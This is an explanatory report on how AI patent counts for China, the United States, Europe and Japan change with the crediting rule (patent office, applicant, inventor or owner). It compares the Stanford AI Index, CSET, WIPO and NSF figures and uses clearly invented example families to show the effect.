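# AI patents in China, the United States, Europe and Japan, and how the counting rule changes the ranking

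## How a patent is credited to a country

Governments and researchers often compare countries' strength in artificial intelligence (AI) by counting patents, usually for China, the United States, Europe and Japan, and sometimes South Korea. Each patent document lists the office that received it, the person or organisation that applied for it, and the inventors with their addresses, and these may be in three different countries. Anyone who compiles national totals has to choose which of these determines a patent's country, and the choice can change which country ranks first.

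### From application to patent

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention for up to 20 years after filing. The right applies only in the territory of the office that granted it. A US patent gives no exclusive right in Japan, but it does prevent anyone from patenting the same invention there, because an invention must be new worldwide to qualify.

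The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that sets standards for economic statistics, describes the application procedure in its *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009). An applicant, usually a company, files a description of the invention and a list of claims, which define what the patent would protect. Examiners compare the application with earlier patents and publications, and judge whether the invention is new, not obvious to a skilled person, and usable in industry. The patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, often well before the examiners decide. When the manual was written, a decision took two to eight years.

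Because of these delays, patent data always show too few patents for recent years, and a count of grants reflects older research than a count of applications. The choice of date can also reverse a ranking. The OECD compared its members' shares of the patents granted by the European Patent Office (EPO) for 2000, using two different dates. Germany led with 29% to the United States' 18% by year of first filing, but the United States led with 26% to Germany's 21% by year of grant.

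### Why one invention appears in several offices

Suppose a US company employs two researchers in Beijing and one in Seattle, who make an invention together. On 1 March 2023, having obtained any licence US law requires for filing first abroad, the company files an application at the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA). This is the priority filing, meaning the first filing for that invention anywhere in the world.

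Under the 1883 Paris Convention, the company now has 12 months to file in other member countries. Each later application keeps 1 March 2023 as its priority date, so nothing a rival publishes in the meantime counts against it. Within the year, the company files at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and at the EPO, a regional office that examines applications for its European member states.

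It could have gained more time by filing an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, runs this system, which puts off the national and regional stages until 30 months after the priority date, here 1 September 2025. A PCT application gives the applicant the option to apply in many countries, but each office makes its own decision, and the application never becomes a worldwide patent. According to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), the PCT route accounts for 53.3% of the applications that offices around the world receive from non-residents.

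The applications in China, the United States and Europe form a patent family, meaning all the filings that protect the same invention. A count of applications would include this invention three times, so analysts who want to count inventions count families instead.

The number of patent families depends on how a family is defined, because one application can claim priority from several earlier ones. The OECD gives an example of five documents that draw on three priority filings in different combinations. The five make a single family if documents only need to be linked directly or through other documents, three overlapping families if all members must have at least one priority filing in common, and four if all their priority filings must match.

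### The four rules, applied to one invention

An office count credits a patent to the country whose office received or granted it. If the count uses the first filing, the invention from Beijing and Seattle counts for China. An applicant count credits the country of the applicant's registered address, which in this case is the United States. An inventor count credits the countries where the named inventors live, so China gets two thirds of the invention and the United States gets one third. An owner count credits the country of the company that controls the applicant, which is also the United States.

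In this example the applicant and the owner are the same company, but they differ when a subsidiary files the application. If the company had applied through a subsidiary registered in Beijing, a count by applicant would have credited the patent to China, while a count by owner would still have credited it to the United States.

The split into thirds is a fractional count. A whole count would give China one patent and the United States another, so one invention would add two to the world total. The OECD recommends fractional counts for regional and world totals, where double counting would distort the sum. Whole counts suit questions about participation, such as how many inventions had at least one inventor in China. Some statistics use only the first-named inventor's country. If the Seattle researcher were named first, they would credit the entire invention to the United States, even though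 most of the team lives in Beijing.

Counts by patent office also follow different rules. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US research centre, assigns each patent family to the place of first filing. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) uses the office of the family's most relevant patent, identified mainly by how often later patents cite it. This method would move the family in the example from China to the United States if its US application drew more citations than the Chinese one. An office's own annual statistics include every application it receives, so the same invention would be counted once each in the Chinese, American and European totals.

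### Ten invented families

The table below contains ten made-up patent families. Family A is the invention from Beijing and Seattle. The others include domestic inventions, an invention from a US company's laboratory in China (E) and three from the Chinese and US subsidiaries of Japanese companies (D, F and H).

| Family (invented) | First filed in | Applicant registered in | Inventors live in | Controlling company in | Also filed abroad? |
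|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | China | United States | China (2), United States (1) | United States | Yes |
| B | China | China | China | China | No |
| C | China | China | China | China | No |
| D | China | China | China | Japan | No |
| E | China | United States | China | United States | Yes |
| F | United States | United States | United States | Japan | Yes |
| G | United States | United States | United States | United States | Yes |
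| H | United States | United States | United States (1), Japan (1) | Japan | Yes |
| I | Japan | Japan | Japan | Japan | Yes |
| J | Japan | Japan | Japan | Japan | No |

The same ten families give these totals:

| Rule | China | United States | Japan | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office count (first filing) | 5 | 3 | 2 | China |
| Applicant count | 3 | 5 | 2 | United States |
| Inventor count, fractional | 4.67 | 2.83 | 2.50 | China |
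| Inventor count, whole | 5 | 4 | 3 | China |
| Owner count | 2 | 3 | 5 | Japan |
| Office count, only families also filed abroad | 2 | 3 | 1 | United States |

Families A and E move from China to the United States when patents are credited by the applicant's address instead of the patent office. Japan comes first under the owner count because D, F and H all belong to Japanese groups that file through local companies. The whole inventor count totals 12 for 10 inventions because A and H each have inventors in two countries and are counted once for each. Under this count, China's lead over the United States narrows from 1.84 to 1.

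Real data contain far less cross-border work than this. In the OECD's figures for applications to the EPO in 2000–2002, the United States had 33.1% by inventor and 34.0% by applicant, and Japan had 16.7% and 16.6%. The difference was larger for small countries with large multinationals. The Netherlands had 2.8% by inventor and 3.4% by applicant, and Luxembourg's share was twice as high by applicant as by inventor. These figures are more than twenty years old and come from one office, so we can't tell from them how large the gap is for AI. They suggest that, for a big country, switching from counting by inventor to counting by applicant may matter less than switching from either to counting by patent office.

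### What each rule measures

A company pays for a patent where it expects the patent to be valuable, so Our World in Data treats the filing location as a rough sign of where inventors expect to develop, make or sell their inventions. The OECD adds that the choice of first office also depends on the cost and quality of a country's patent system and the size of its market. Many Canadian firms, for example, file first in the United States and only later, if at all, in Canada. A count by patent office therefore reflects how attractive a country's market and patent system are, and is a poor guide to where the research took place.

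The OECD recommends counting patents by inventor address to show where research is done. The address given is usually that of the laboratory where the inventor works. This method credits a country for work done there even when a foreign company owns the patent. It suits questions about a country's skills and research base, but it does not show who profits from the invention.

The applicant count shows who holds the right to a patent. It credits a country with its firms' inventions wherever their laboratories are, so the Netherlands, Switzerland and Finland do better on it than on the inventor count. It can mislead because some multinationals file patents through specialised affiliates, whose location may be chosen for tax reasons.

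An owner count corrects this by tracing each applicant to its parent company. Patent documents do not identify the parent, so the analyst has to match company names against separate ownership records. If the parent is registered offshore, the patent can still be credited to a place where no research is done.

Addresses may also be missing. When a first filing didn't give the first applicant's country, WIPO (2015) searched in turn the applicant's address and name, records of matching companies, the other members of the patent family, and the inventors' countries of residence. For some historical records it fell back on the office of first filing. This last step replaces an applicant count with an office count, and its errors are hard to notice because it usually gives the right country. Guidetti and colleagues cite a 99.9% probability that a patent filed in China with no family members elsewhere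 has a Chinese applicant. They still looked up the missing applicant countries by hand, because the gaps were largest for China, South Korea and Japan.

### Home advantage and the world totals

Applicants tend to file first in their own country, and many file nowhere else. Any single patent office's figures therefore overstate its own country's share of the world's inventions. Statisticians call this home advantage, or home bias.

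Applicants worldwide filed 3.9 million patent applications across all technologies in 2025, according to WIPO (2026). Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports that WIPO attributed about 1.9 million of these to China, 489,766 to the United States and 466,301 to Japan. WIPO credits each application to the country of its first-named applicant, and an invention filed in four offices counts four times. The figures exclude utility models, a lesser right with lighter requirements, of which China alone accounted for 3.2 million in 2024.

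WIPO's *Patents highlights* reports that in 2024 the USPTO received 603,194 applications and the Japan Patent Office (JPO) received 306,855, a ratio of almost two to one. Counted by the applicant's origin, the ratio was only 1.2 to one, with 501,831 applications from the United States and 419,132 from Japan. Japanese companies file many applications abroad, and the American market attracts applicants from many countries. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) reports that non-residents filed about 333,000 applications at the USPTO, more than half its total. At the CNIPA, only about one application in ten came from a non-resident.

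Europe is hard to count under both rules. One application to the EPO can lead to protection in many countries, whereas elsewhere a company would need a separate filing for each country. WIPO counts such an application once in its "absolute" count, which it uses for totals by origin, and several times in its "equivalent" count. The EPO's 2024 total of 199,402 applications also excludes applications filed only at the German, French or other national offices.

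Whether a count includes domestic filings makes a large difference for China. Only 6.9% of Chinese applicants' filings in 2024 went to foreign offices, compared with 46% for US applicants and 43% for Japanese applicants. The United States ranked first in filings abroad with 231,536, followed by Japan with 181,963 and China with 123,714. Chinese applicants accounted for nearly 70% of the world's patent families in 2022, but in 2020–2021 they had 12.4% of the families that included a filing abroad, behind the United States with 20.6% and Japan with 18%.

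Analysts therefore often count only international families, those with protection sought in more than one country, because foreign filing costs money and applicants are assumed to pay only for inventions they value. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, since a company with a home market as large as China's has less need to file elsewhere. WIPO says that China's preference for filing at a single office is to be expected for an economy of that size. A family filed in only one country may be worthless, or its owner may have no plans to sell abroad.

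The ranking also depends on what counts as an international patent. One common measure is PCT applications, where China leads. WIPO's *International patent applications by origin (PCT System)* (2026) estimates 73,718 for China in 2025, 52,617 for the United States and 47,922 for Japan. China also led in 2024, with 69,991 against 54,227 for the United States, although it came third for filings abroad that year. Part of the difference may be that a PCT application only keeps open the option of seeking patents abroad, and many applicants let that option lapse before they reach any foreign office. A stricter measure, the OECD's "triadic" family, requires applications at the EPO and the JPO and a grant from the USPTO, so an invention that a Chinese company protects in China, the United States and Europe, but not in Japan, does not qualify.

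### How analysts pick out AI patents

Analysts have to identify AI patents before they can credit them to countries. Guidetti and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted definition of an AI patent, and AI keeps expanding into other fields. Analysts use three identification methods, often in combination.

The oldest method of identifying AI patents relies on classification codes. Examiners give each application one or more codes that describe its technical subject. In the International Patent Classification, G stands for physics, G06 for computing and G06F for electrical digital data processing, with finer groups below. A related system, the Cooperative Patent Classification, has a group for machine learning, G06N 20/00. The analyst draws up a list of codes and takes every patent that carries one of them. The codes work the same way for patents in Chinese, Japanese and English,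 which helps in international comparisons. However, they cannot separate relevant from irrelevant patents within one code, and a patent for a program that detects tumours with a neural network may carry only a medical code.

A keyword search finds patents whose title, abstract or full text contains chosen terms, such as "neural network". It can find that tumour detector, but it can also return a toy that helps children with "learning", and it misses inventions described in other words.

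A trained classifier is a program that learns from examples to distinguish AI patents from others. People first label a sample of patents as AI or not AI. The program finds patterns in the text, and sometimes in the codes and citations, that separate the two groups, then gives every other patent a score. The analyst chooses the score above which a patent counts as AI. The result depends on the labelled sample, so if it includes few Chinese patents, the classifier may work poorly on them.

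Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods works. Precision is the share of the selected patents that concern AI, and recall is the share of all AI patents that the method finds. If 100 patents in a collection of 1,000 concern AI, and a keyword search returns 80 patents of which 60 concern AI, its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). With a longer list of keywords, the search returns 150 patents, of which 90 concern AI, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 60%. The first search understates the number of AI patents by a fifth, and the second overstates it by half.

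Errors distort a ranking of countries mainly when they affect some countries more than others. Suppose two countries have 100 AI families each, and an English keyword search finds 90 in one and 60 in the other because translators of the second country's abstracts chose different terms. The first country will appear to be 50% ahead, even if every patent found is a genuine AI patent. High precision, such as the 97% that one classifier of AI patents reaches, does not prevent this. An analyst also has to measure recall separately for each country.

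## Counts by patent office: the Stanford AI Index and the CSET data

The most quoted figures on AI patents come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In its count, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 (97,990 of 131,121), the United States for 12.1% (15,920) and Europe for 3% (3,890). Japan and South Korea are counted under "rest of the world", which had 13,660, rather than listed separately.

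The chapter's text gives the American total as 15,290, but its chart shows 15,920. The chart must be right, because only 15,920 fits the published share and the published rate per person. The regional figures add up to about 870 more than the world total. According to a footnote in the appendix, duplicates sometimes remain within a patent family, and Stanford HAI removes them separately for each statistic. A family is therefore probably sometimes counted once in the world total but also once in each of two countries' totals. The excess is less than 1% and does not affect the ranking.

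### What "country" means in the AI Index

Stanford HAI credits each patent family to the "publication authority of the earliest recorded grant publication", meaning the patent office that first granted a patent on the invention. The 74.2% is therefore the share of AI inventions whose first grant came from the CNIPA, whoever applied and wherever the research took place. This rule is in the methods appendix, more than 300 pages after the patents section, which calls the United States the "next major contributor" after China. A reader could easily take that phrase to mean American inventors or companies.

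This is an office count that assigns each invention to the office that grants a patent first, rather than the office of first filing. Suppose a Japanese company files an invention at the JPO in 2019 and at the USPTO in 2020. If the USPTO grants its patent in 2022 and the JPO in 2023, the AI Index counts the invention for the United States. The rule favours offices that decide quickly and attract many foreign applicants.

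One of the chapter's charts compares the technical content of countries' AI patents and lists the EPO and WIPO alongside France and Japan. The EPO belongs there if patents are counted by patent office. WIPO's inclusion is harder to explain, because it grants no patents and so cannot be the first office to grant one.

Stanford HAI takes its records from PATSTAT, the EPO's worldwide patent database. It searches titles and abstracts for AI keywords, searches separately by classification code, and merges the results, which raises recall but somewhat lowers precision. It machine-translates foreign-language texts before the keyword search and uses manual checks to reduce false positives. The appendix gives no precision or recall for any country. Since about three quarters of the total comes from China, a systematic error in the translated Chinese abstracts would distort the world total as well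 as China's share.

### Shares since 2010

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* used the same rule for the years up to 2023. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* lists that edition's yearly shares, and the table below adds the 2024 shares from the newer edition. "All others" is mostly Japan and South Korea.

| Year of grant | China | United States | Europe | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
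| 2010 | 13.4% | 40.0% | 8.6% | 38.0% |
| 2015 | 25.8% | 42.8% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| 2017 | 36.9% | 34.5% | 6.6% | 22.1% |
| 2020 | 50.2% | 26.5% | 4.1% | 19.2% |
| 2022 | 64.9% | 17.5% | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| 2023 | 69.7% | 14.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% | 10.8% |

China passed the United States in 2017. The American share peaked in 2015 and has fallen in every year since except 2019.

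The United States and Europe both had more AI patents in 2024 than in 2010, although their shares of the world total fell. The United States had 40% of the world's 3,833 patents in 2010, or about 1,500, and about ten times as many in 2024. Europe's total grew about twelvefold over the same period, while its share fell by two thirds. China's total rose from about 500 patents to almost 98,000.

The most recent change is different, because the American number seems to have fallen. The American share in the 2025 edition works out at about 17,300 patents for 2023, compared with 15,920 for 2024. The comparison is uncertain because Stanford HAI revises its data between editions. Its 8.2% growth rate for 2024 implies a world total of about 121,200 patents for 2023, while the previous edition gave 122,511. This 1% revision is too small to explain an 8% fall in the American number, unless most of it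 concerned American patents.

China's share of the AI patents granted in 2023 alone was 69.7%. Visual Capitalist misreads this figure as proof that China has "accumulated 70% of global AI patents". China's share of all the AI patents granted since 2010 must be lower, because its share was lower in every earlier year.

### Patents per person

The AI Index also gives each country's patents per 100,000 inhabitants, although its text prints these figures with percentage signs ("14.3%" for South Korea). Multiplying these rates by population gives the approximate totals marked "about" in this table, for countries that the main breakdown leaves out.

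| Place | AI patents granted, 2024 | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97,990 | 6.95 |
| United States | 15,920 | 4.68 |
| South Korea | about 7,400 | 14.31 |
| Japan | about 5,300 | 4.30 |
| Germany | about 1,100 | 1.30 |
| Luxembourg | about 80 | 12.25 |

Per 100,000 people, South Korea moves from third place to first, with twice China's rate. China has more than six times as many patents as the United States in total, but only about one and a half times as many per person. The US rate is just 9% higher than Japan's. Europe is behind on both measures, with 3,890 patents for more than 500 million people, or less than 0.8 per 100,000.

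In these estimates, South Korea and Japan account for more than nine tenths of the "rest of the world" category, and each has more AI patents than all of Europe. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) also finds that Europe plays only a marginal role in granted AI patents.

Luxembourg ranks second with only about 80 patents, so a few dozen more or fewer would change its rank. For every country, the rate divides the patents its office granted to applicants from anywhere by the country's own population. About half of all patent applications in the United States come from abroad, so the rate is a poor measure of how inventive Americans are.

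South Korea's rate fell from 17.27 in 2023 to 14.31 in 2024, and the American and Japanese rates also fell. China's rate rose from 6.08 to 6.95.

### The CSET data

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, maintains the other widely used count by patent office, which Our World in Data uses for its charts. According to the Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset covers more than 360,000 AI-related patent families from 52 patent offices. It credits each family to the office where it was first filed, in the year of that filing. The invention in the example above is therefore a Japanese patent of 2019 in the CSET data, whereas the AI Index counts it as an American patent of 2022.

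The two datasets also define a granted patent differently. CSET counts a patent family as granted once any office in the world has granted one of its applications, but it still assigns the family to the office where it was first filed. An invention first filed in China and granted only in the United States is therefore a granted Chinese patent in the CSET data and a granted American patent in the AI Index.

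CSET warns that its figures cannot show how many AI patents Americans own, because so many applications in the United States come from overseas. Yet the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the related online tracker calls the country of first filing a good proxy for the country of the inventor or organisation. Both statements can be true because many of the overseas applications at the USPTO are second filings of inventions first filed at home, and a first-filing count leaves these out of the American total. That total still includes inventions from Canadian firms that file first in the United States and from foreign companies' American laboratories. The proxy is probably better than the warning suggests, though the documentation gives no error rate for it.

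Stanford HAI used CSET's data for the AI Index until it switched to PATSTAT for the 2025 edition, so there are two sets of shares for 2022. IP CloseUp's *China has Tripled U.S. A.I. Patent Output* (2024) gives the CSET shares of granted patents as 62% for China, 21% for the United States and 2% for the European Union and the United Kingdom together, with no separate figure for Japan. The PATSTAT shares for the same year are 64.9% for China, 17.5% for the United States and 3.0% for Europe as a whole.

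The two sources select AI patents by different methods but agree closely on recent shares, which is some evidence that the selection method does not create China's lead. Both count by patent office, so their agreement provides no evidence about where the inventors or owners are.

According to Voronoi, a website for data charts, China passed the United States in 2013 in the CSET series and in 2017 in the PATSTAT series. The difference could come from which patents each series counts as AI, which patent offices it covers, or which dates it uses. For example, a series dated by first filing would show China's rise some years before a series dated by grant. The published shares are not enough to separate these effects.

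### Home-only filing

Both datasets count families, so an American invention patented in five countries counts once, the same as a Chinese invention filed only at the CNIPA. This raises the share of countries whose applicants rarely file abroad, mainly China. Visual Capitalist reports that 7.3% of Chinese patents are filed internationally, and IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) reports that international families are a small part of generative AI filings worldwide.

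A patent family filed only in China can only have its first filing and first grant there, so both datasets credit it to China. Families with members abroad can move to another country's count under the AI Index's rule. Japanese applicants make over 40% of their filings abroad, across all technologies, so the rule probably moves some inventions from Japan's count to that of the United States. It could also move some from Europe's count. The Index's figures do not show how many families move.

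### Europe's separate offices

A German company can protect an invention in Germany through the German patent office or the EPO. If it uses the EPO, neither dataset counts the invention for Germany. The AI Index's rate of 1.30 patents per 100,000 Germans therefore leaves out every invention first patented through the EPO. Comparing this rate with Japan's 4.30 is unfair, because Japan has no regional office as an alternative to the JPO.

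The nine European countries in the Index's list of rates per person together have about 2,200 of Europe's 3,890 patents. Grants by the EPO probably account for much of the difference. If so, the European total is a better guide than the national totals, although it still excludes European inventions that were first granted a patent on another continent.

The same problem is easier to see in the CSET data. Our World in Data's *AI patent applications* (2026) lists "European Patent Organization" (EPO) as a separate entry beside Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the other national offices. Our World in Data builds its regional totals from the country figures, but its description does not state whether the total for Europe includes the EPO entry. Any comparison of Europe with China on that chart depends on this, because leaving out the EPO could remove a large part of Europe's filings. The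 same uncertainty affects Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to AI per million people* (2026), because the EPO has no population to divide by.

### Grants or applications

The AI Index counts only grants, while the Our World in Data chart counts applications. An application shows that someone was willing to pay to file it, and a grant shows that an examiner accepted at least part of it. Counting grants therefore removes weak applications, but the count also depends on how strict and how fast each office is.

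According to Visual Capitalist, China granted 55 patents for every 100 applications across all technologies in 2023, compared with 70 in Japan. At those rates, counting applications instead of grants would raise China's total relative to Japan's by about a quarter. The effect could be larger for AI, where figures from China's industry ministry suggest only 32 grants for every 100 applications.

Such ratios are easy to misread as success rates. Suppose an office takes three years to decide on each application and grants 60% of them, while the number it receives grows by 25% a year. If it receives 100 applications in the first year, it receives 195 in the fourth, when it grants 60 of the original 100. Its ratio for the fourth year is 31%, about half the true success rate. If the ministry compared grants and applications from the same period, a low ratio for Chinese AI patents may reflect rapid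 growth in filings as well as poor applications.

It is also unclear whether the CSET series of applications includes granted patents. Our World in Data describes the series as "including pending applications", which implies that it does. According to its notes on method, however, a family counts as an application only if all its documents are still pending. The first definition covers every invention filed, while the second leaves out those already granted, which would make a country whose patents are granted quickly look weaker than it is. The column descriptions in the underlying dataset fit the first definition better, since they describe granted patents as filings that an office "subsequently granted".

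### Why the last years are incomplete

CSET released the data behind the April 2026 charts in March 2026. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the data would be missing most applications filed after September 2024. A chart by filing year would show almost no applications for 2025 and would lack the last few months of 2024. A reader could mistake this drop for a collapse in AI research.

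The 18-month delay explains only part of the gap, since the April 2026 charts stop at 2021. Some offices take years to release data on some of their patents, and the Emerging Technology Observatory marks each year in its dataset as complete or incomplete. Our World in Data leaves out the recent years, and the period it covers moves forward with later updates. Our World in Data (2025) covered 2014–2019, and the April 2026 charts cover 2016–2021.

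Missing data can change the ranking as well as the totals. If one office publishes promptly and another takes three years, the first office's country will have an inflated share of patents in the latest years until the second office's records arrive.

A count of granted patents by filing year stays incomplete for longer. Some inventions first filed in 2021 are still waiting for a decision, and each one granted will raise the 2021 total. The AI Index counts patents by the year they are granted, so its figure for a past year changes little, but its newest figure reflects older research. According to the OECD, a decision takes two to eight years, so most patents granted in 2024 come from applications filed between 2016 and 2022.

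Neither dataset therefore covers much of the patenting since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. IPWatchdog reports that generative AI patent families involving text rose from 3,400 in 2023 to nearly 11,800 in 2025. Most of that growth is too recent to appear in the AI Index's count of 2024 grants, and all of it came after the 2016–2021 period that CSET's figures cover.

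## Counts by where inventors live: WIPO and the US National Science Foundation

Counts by patent office show where people want patent protection, which is often not where they did the research. WIPO and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, publish AI patent counts based on inventors' addresses instead. WIPO's count covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code), while the NSF's covers AI as a whole. China leads by a wide margin in both, and its lead over the United States is larger than in comparable counts by patent office.

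### Generative AI inventions since 2014

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts 37,808 new GenAI patent families in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 (18,862) and 2.7 times as many as in 2023 (about 14,000). They made up 8.7% of all new AI patent families in 2025. A family is counted when an office first publishes one of its documents, even if no examiner has approved it, so these are mostly applications, and many may never become patents.

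Inventors living in China contributed more than 43,000 of the 56,670 patent families from 2024 and 2025, or about 76%. Their share was about 70% in WIPO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers 2014–2023. The total for inventors living in the United States rose from about 1,185 families in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025, and the total for those in Japan rose from 398 to 3,835.

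| Inventors living in | Families, 2014–2023 | Growth per year, 2023–2025 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38,210 | 64% | 1 |
| United States | 6,276 | 92% | 2 |
| South Korea | 4,155 | 21% | 4 |
| Japan | 3,409 | 210% | 3 |
| India | 1,350 | 63% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 714 | 69% | 8 |
| Germany | 708 | 85% | 6 |

The rankings come from WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*, which ranks Canada seventh, Israel ninth and Switzerland tenth. WIPO gives no total for Europe. Germany and the United Kingdom together had at most 1,422 patent families in 2014–2023, less than 3% of the world total and only slightly more than India had.

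Most of Japan's rise comes from SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group. It had 2,978 families published in 2024 and 2025, nearly all of them in 2025, from applications filed in 2023. If its inventors live in Japan, SoftBank accounts for about three quarters of the Japanese total for 2025. The remaining 860 or so families are still twice the 2023 figure. SoftBank's applications will add to counts of granted patents only if examiners approve them.

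SoftBank is also the largest owner of generative AI patent families since 2014, with 2,985. Four Chinese organisations follow: Tencent (2,702), the insurer Ping An (2,240), Baidu (1,902) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (1,396). The largest American owners are Alphabet (1,083), Microsoft (865) and IBM (821). Samsung has 777 and Bosch, the only European company in the top 25, has 368. The 25 largest owners hold only about 22% of all families, so a single company rarely affects a country's total as much as SoftBank affects Japan's.

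Faster publication raises China's most recent totals. WIPO notes that the Chinese office publishes applications sooner, on average, than the usual 18 months after filing. This matters in a field that grows so quickly. Suppose inventors in two countries file equal numbers of applications, and filings double every year. If one country's office publishes six months earlier than the other's, that country's total for any given year will be about 40% higher.

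WIPO's method of finding generative AI patents also adds some error. It collects candidates with keyword and classification searches and about a hundred plain-language prompts, then runs a trained classifier to remove patents on other kinds of AI. On a test sample, the classifier had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. If those rates held for 2025, about 30,200 of the 37,808 families counted would be for generative AI, and the classifier would have wrongly rejected about 3,400 others, so the count would be about an eighth too high. The test did not cover inventions that the initial searches missed, and WIPO gives no separate error rates for Chinese, Japanese or American patents.

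### The same inventions counted by office and by inventor

WIPO uses whole counts, crediting a patent family once to each country where at least one of its inventors lives. If a record has no inventor address, WIPO uses the country of first filing.

The seven totals in the table add up to 54,822, although the collection for 2014–2023 contains only about 54,000 families. The excess comes from families with inventors in more than one country. WIPO puts the seven countries' joint share of the collection at 98% in one passage and 94% in another. If those shares count each family once, teams spread across these countries produced at most about 4% of the inventions under the first figure, or 8% under the second. A fractional count would barely change China's total, but it could lower the American total noticeably if most of the mixed teams include someone in the United States.

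WIPO also counted these families by the offices where applicants filed them. More than 40,000 included a filing in China, more than 10,700 a filing in the United States, and more than 3,100 a filing at the EPO. In the whole collection, 6,276 families had an American inventor, so at least 4,400 of the families filed in the United States, or about two fifths, had no American inventor.

Counting patents by where inventors live instead of by office lowers the American total by about 40% and the Chinese total by only about 5%, because the American office receives far more inventions from abroad than the Chinese one. China's lead therefore grows from 3.7:1 to 6.1:1.

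The effect is smaller in datasets such as CSET's that count patents only at the office of first filing, because they already exclude foreign applicants' second filings from the US total.

### The NSF's count of granted AI patents

The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, publishes *Science and Engineering Indicators* every two years. One part of the 2026 edition, *Translation to Impact*, counts about 110,000 AI patent families that received their first grant in 2024. About 75% came from inventors in China, 7,600 from inventors in the United States, almost 6,400 from South Korea and almost 5,800 from Japan.

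That leaves roughly 7,700 families for the rest of the world. India had 954 of these, according to *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026), a chart from NCSES, the NSF's statistics centre. The European Union must therefore have had fewer than about 6,700, since the remainder also includes Britain, Canada, Taiwan and Israel.

The NSF uses fractional counts. Like Stanford's AI Index, it takes its data from PATSTAT and dates each patent family by its first grant. Comparing the two counts shows roughly how the results change when patents are counted by inventors' addresses instead of by patent office. The table shows shares of the world total because the two sources define AI differently. The AI Index shares for South Korea and Japan are estimates based on its per-capita figures.

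| Share of AI families first granted in 2024 | By office of first grant (Stanford HAI) | By inventors' residence (National Science Board) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 74.2% | about 75% |
| United States | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| South Korea | about 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Japan | about 4.0% | 5.3% |

China's share hardly changes, while the American share falls by more than two fifths and Japan's rises by about a third. These changes fit the AI Index's rule, which probably counts some Japanese inventions as American.

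Some of the American fall probably also comes from how the NSF defines a patent family. It uses the broadest definition, under which an indirect link between documents is enough. American companies often file several applications based on one original description. The NSF's definition merges these into one family, which is counted only once, in the year of its first grant. Inventors in the United States received 12,000 AI patents from the USPTO in 2024, yet the NSF credits them with only 7,600 families worldwide for that year. Later patents from families that already had a grant could explain much of this gap.

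The shares could also depend on which patents are counted as AI. To prepare the NSF's data, the analysis company Science-Metrix had a language model judge whether each of nearly 250,000 patent classification codes was relevant to 47 technology areas (Roberge, 2026, *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*). The NSF's AI category also includes "autonomy" and "related advances", so it may cover some inventions that the AI Index leaves out. The NSF's method, unlike the AI Index's, does not depend on translated abstracts.

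Provisional applications would also make the American total too low if a study looked only at first filings. A provisional application is a cheap placeholder that secures an early filing date before the applicant files a full application. PATSTAT often has no inventor, address or classification code for it, so the count would miss the whole family. Roberge reports that about 3 million of 35 million families have an incomplete first filing of some kind, with the United States and some European countries overrepresented. Science-Metrix instead uses the first full application in the family.

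Counting grants also puts India at a disadvantage. India ranks fifth in WIPO's count of generative AI patent applications, but its patent office takes about five years to decide on an application, and PATSTAT has only part of the office's data. For Italy, Science-Metrix had to count applications because PATSTAT's records of Italian grants are incomplete, so the Italian total is somewhat too high.

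### When inventors' addresses are missing

Counting patents by where inventors live requires each inventor's address, which many patent records lack. Science-Metrix fills the gaps in steps like those WIPO uses for missing applicant countries. It searches the whole patent family for inventors' addresses, then for applicants' addresses, and if it finds neither, it uses the country of the patent office.

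If a team with inventors in Shanghai and Seoul applies for a patent only in China, and the record gives no addresses for the inventors or applicants, the NSF's method would credit the entire invention to China. If the team had also applied in the United States, the American record would probably show where each inventor lived, and South Korea would get its share of the credit.

Families filed only at home are the most exposed to this error because they have no foreign record to fill the gap. In Guidetti and colleagues' data, applicants' countries are missing most often for China, South Korea and Japan. The same may be true of inventors' addresses, though Roberge doesn't single out Asian offices. Neither WIPO nor the NSF reports how many AI families it assigned by the patent office alone.

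The guess is usually right for China, so China's total is probably close to the truth. However, part of the inventor count may be an office count, so the close match between China's shares by office and by inventor is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The NSF's "international" families

The NSF describes its AI families as "international", and the National Science Board writes that they represent patents granted through the PCT. A reader could conclude that the count includes only inventions whose owners sought protection abroad, and that China therefore has 75% of the AI patents worth the cost of foreign filing. A summary by AAU, an association of American research universities, also credits inventors in China with the most "international patents" in AI.

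The label almost certainly means only that the NSF counts patents from offices around the world. It can't refer to patents granted under the PCT, because the PCT grants none. In the notes to its charts, the Board describes families granted at any office in PATSTAT, with no requirement to file in another country. Roberge also explains how to assign inventions that have no related patent anywhere else, which would be unnecessary if the count excluded them.

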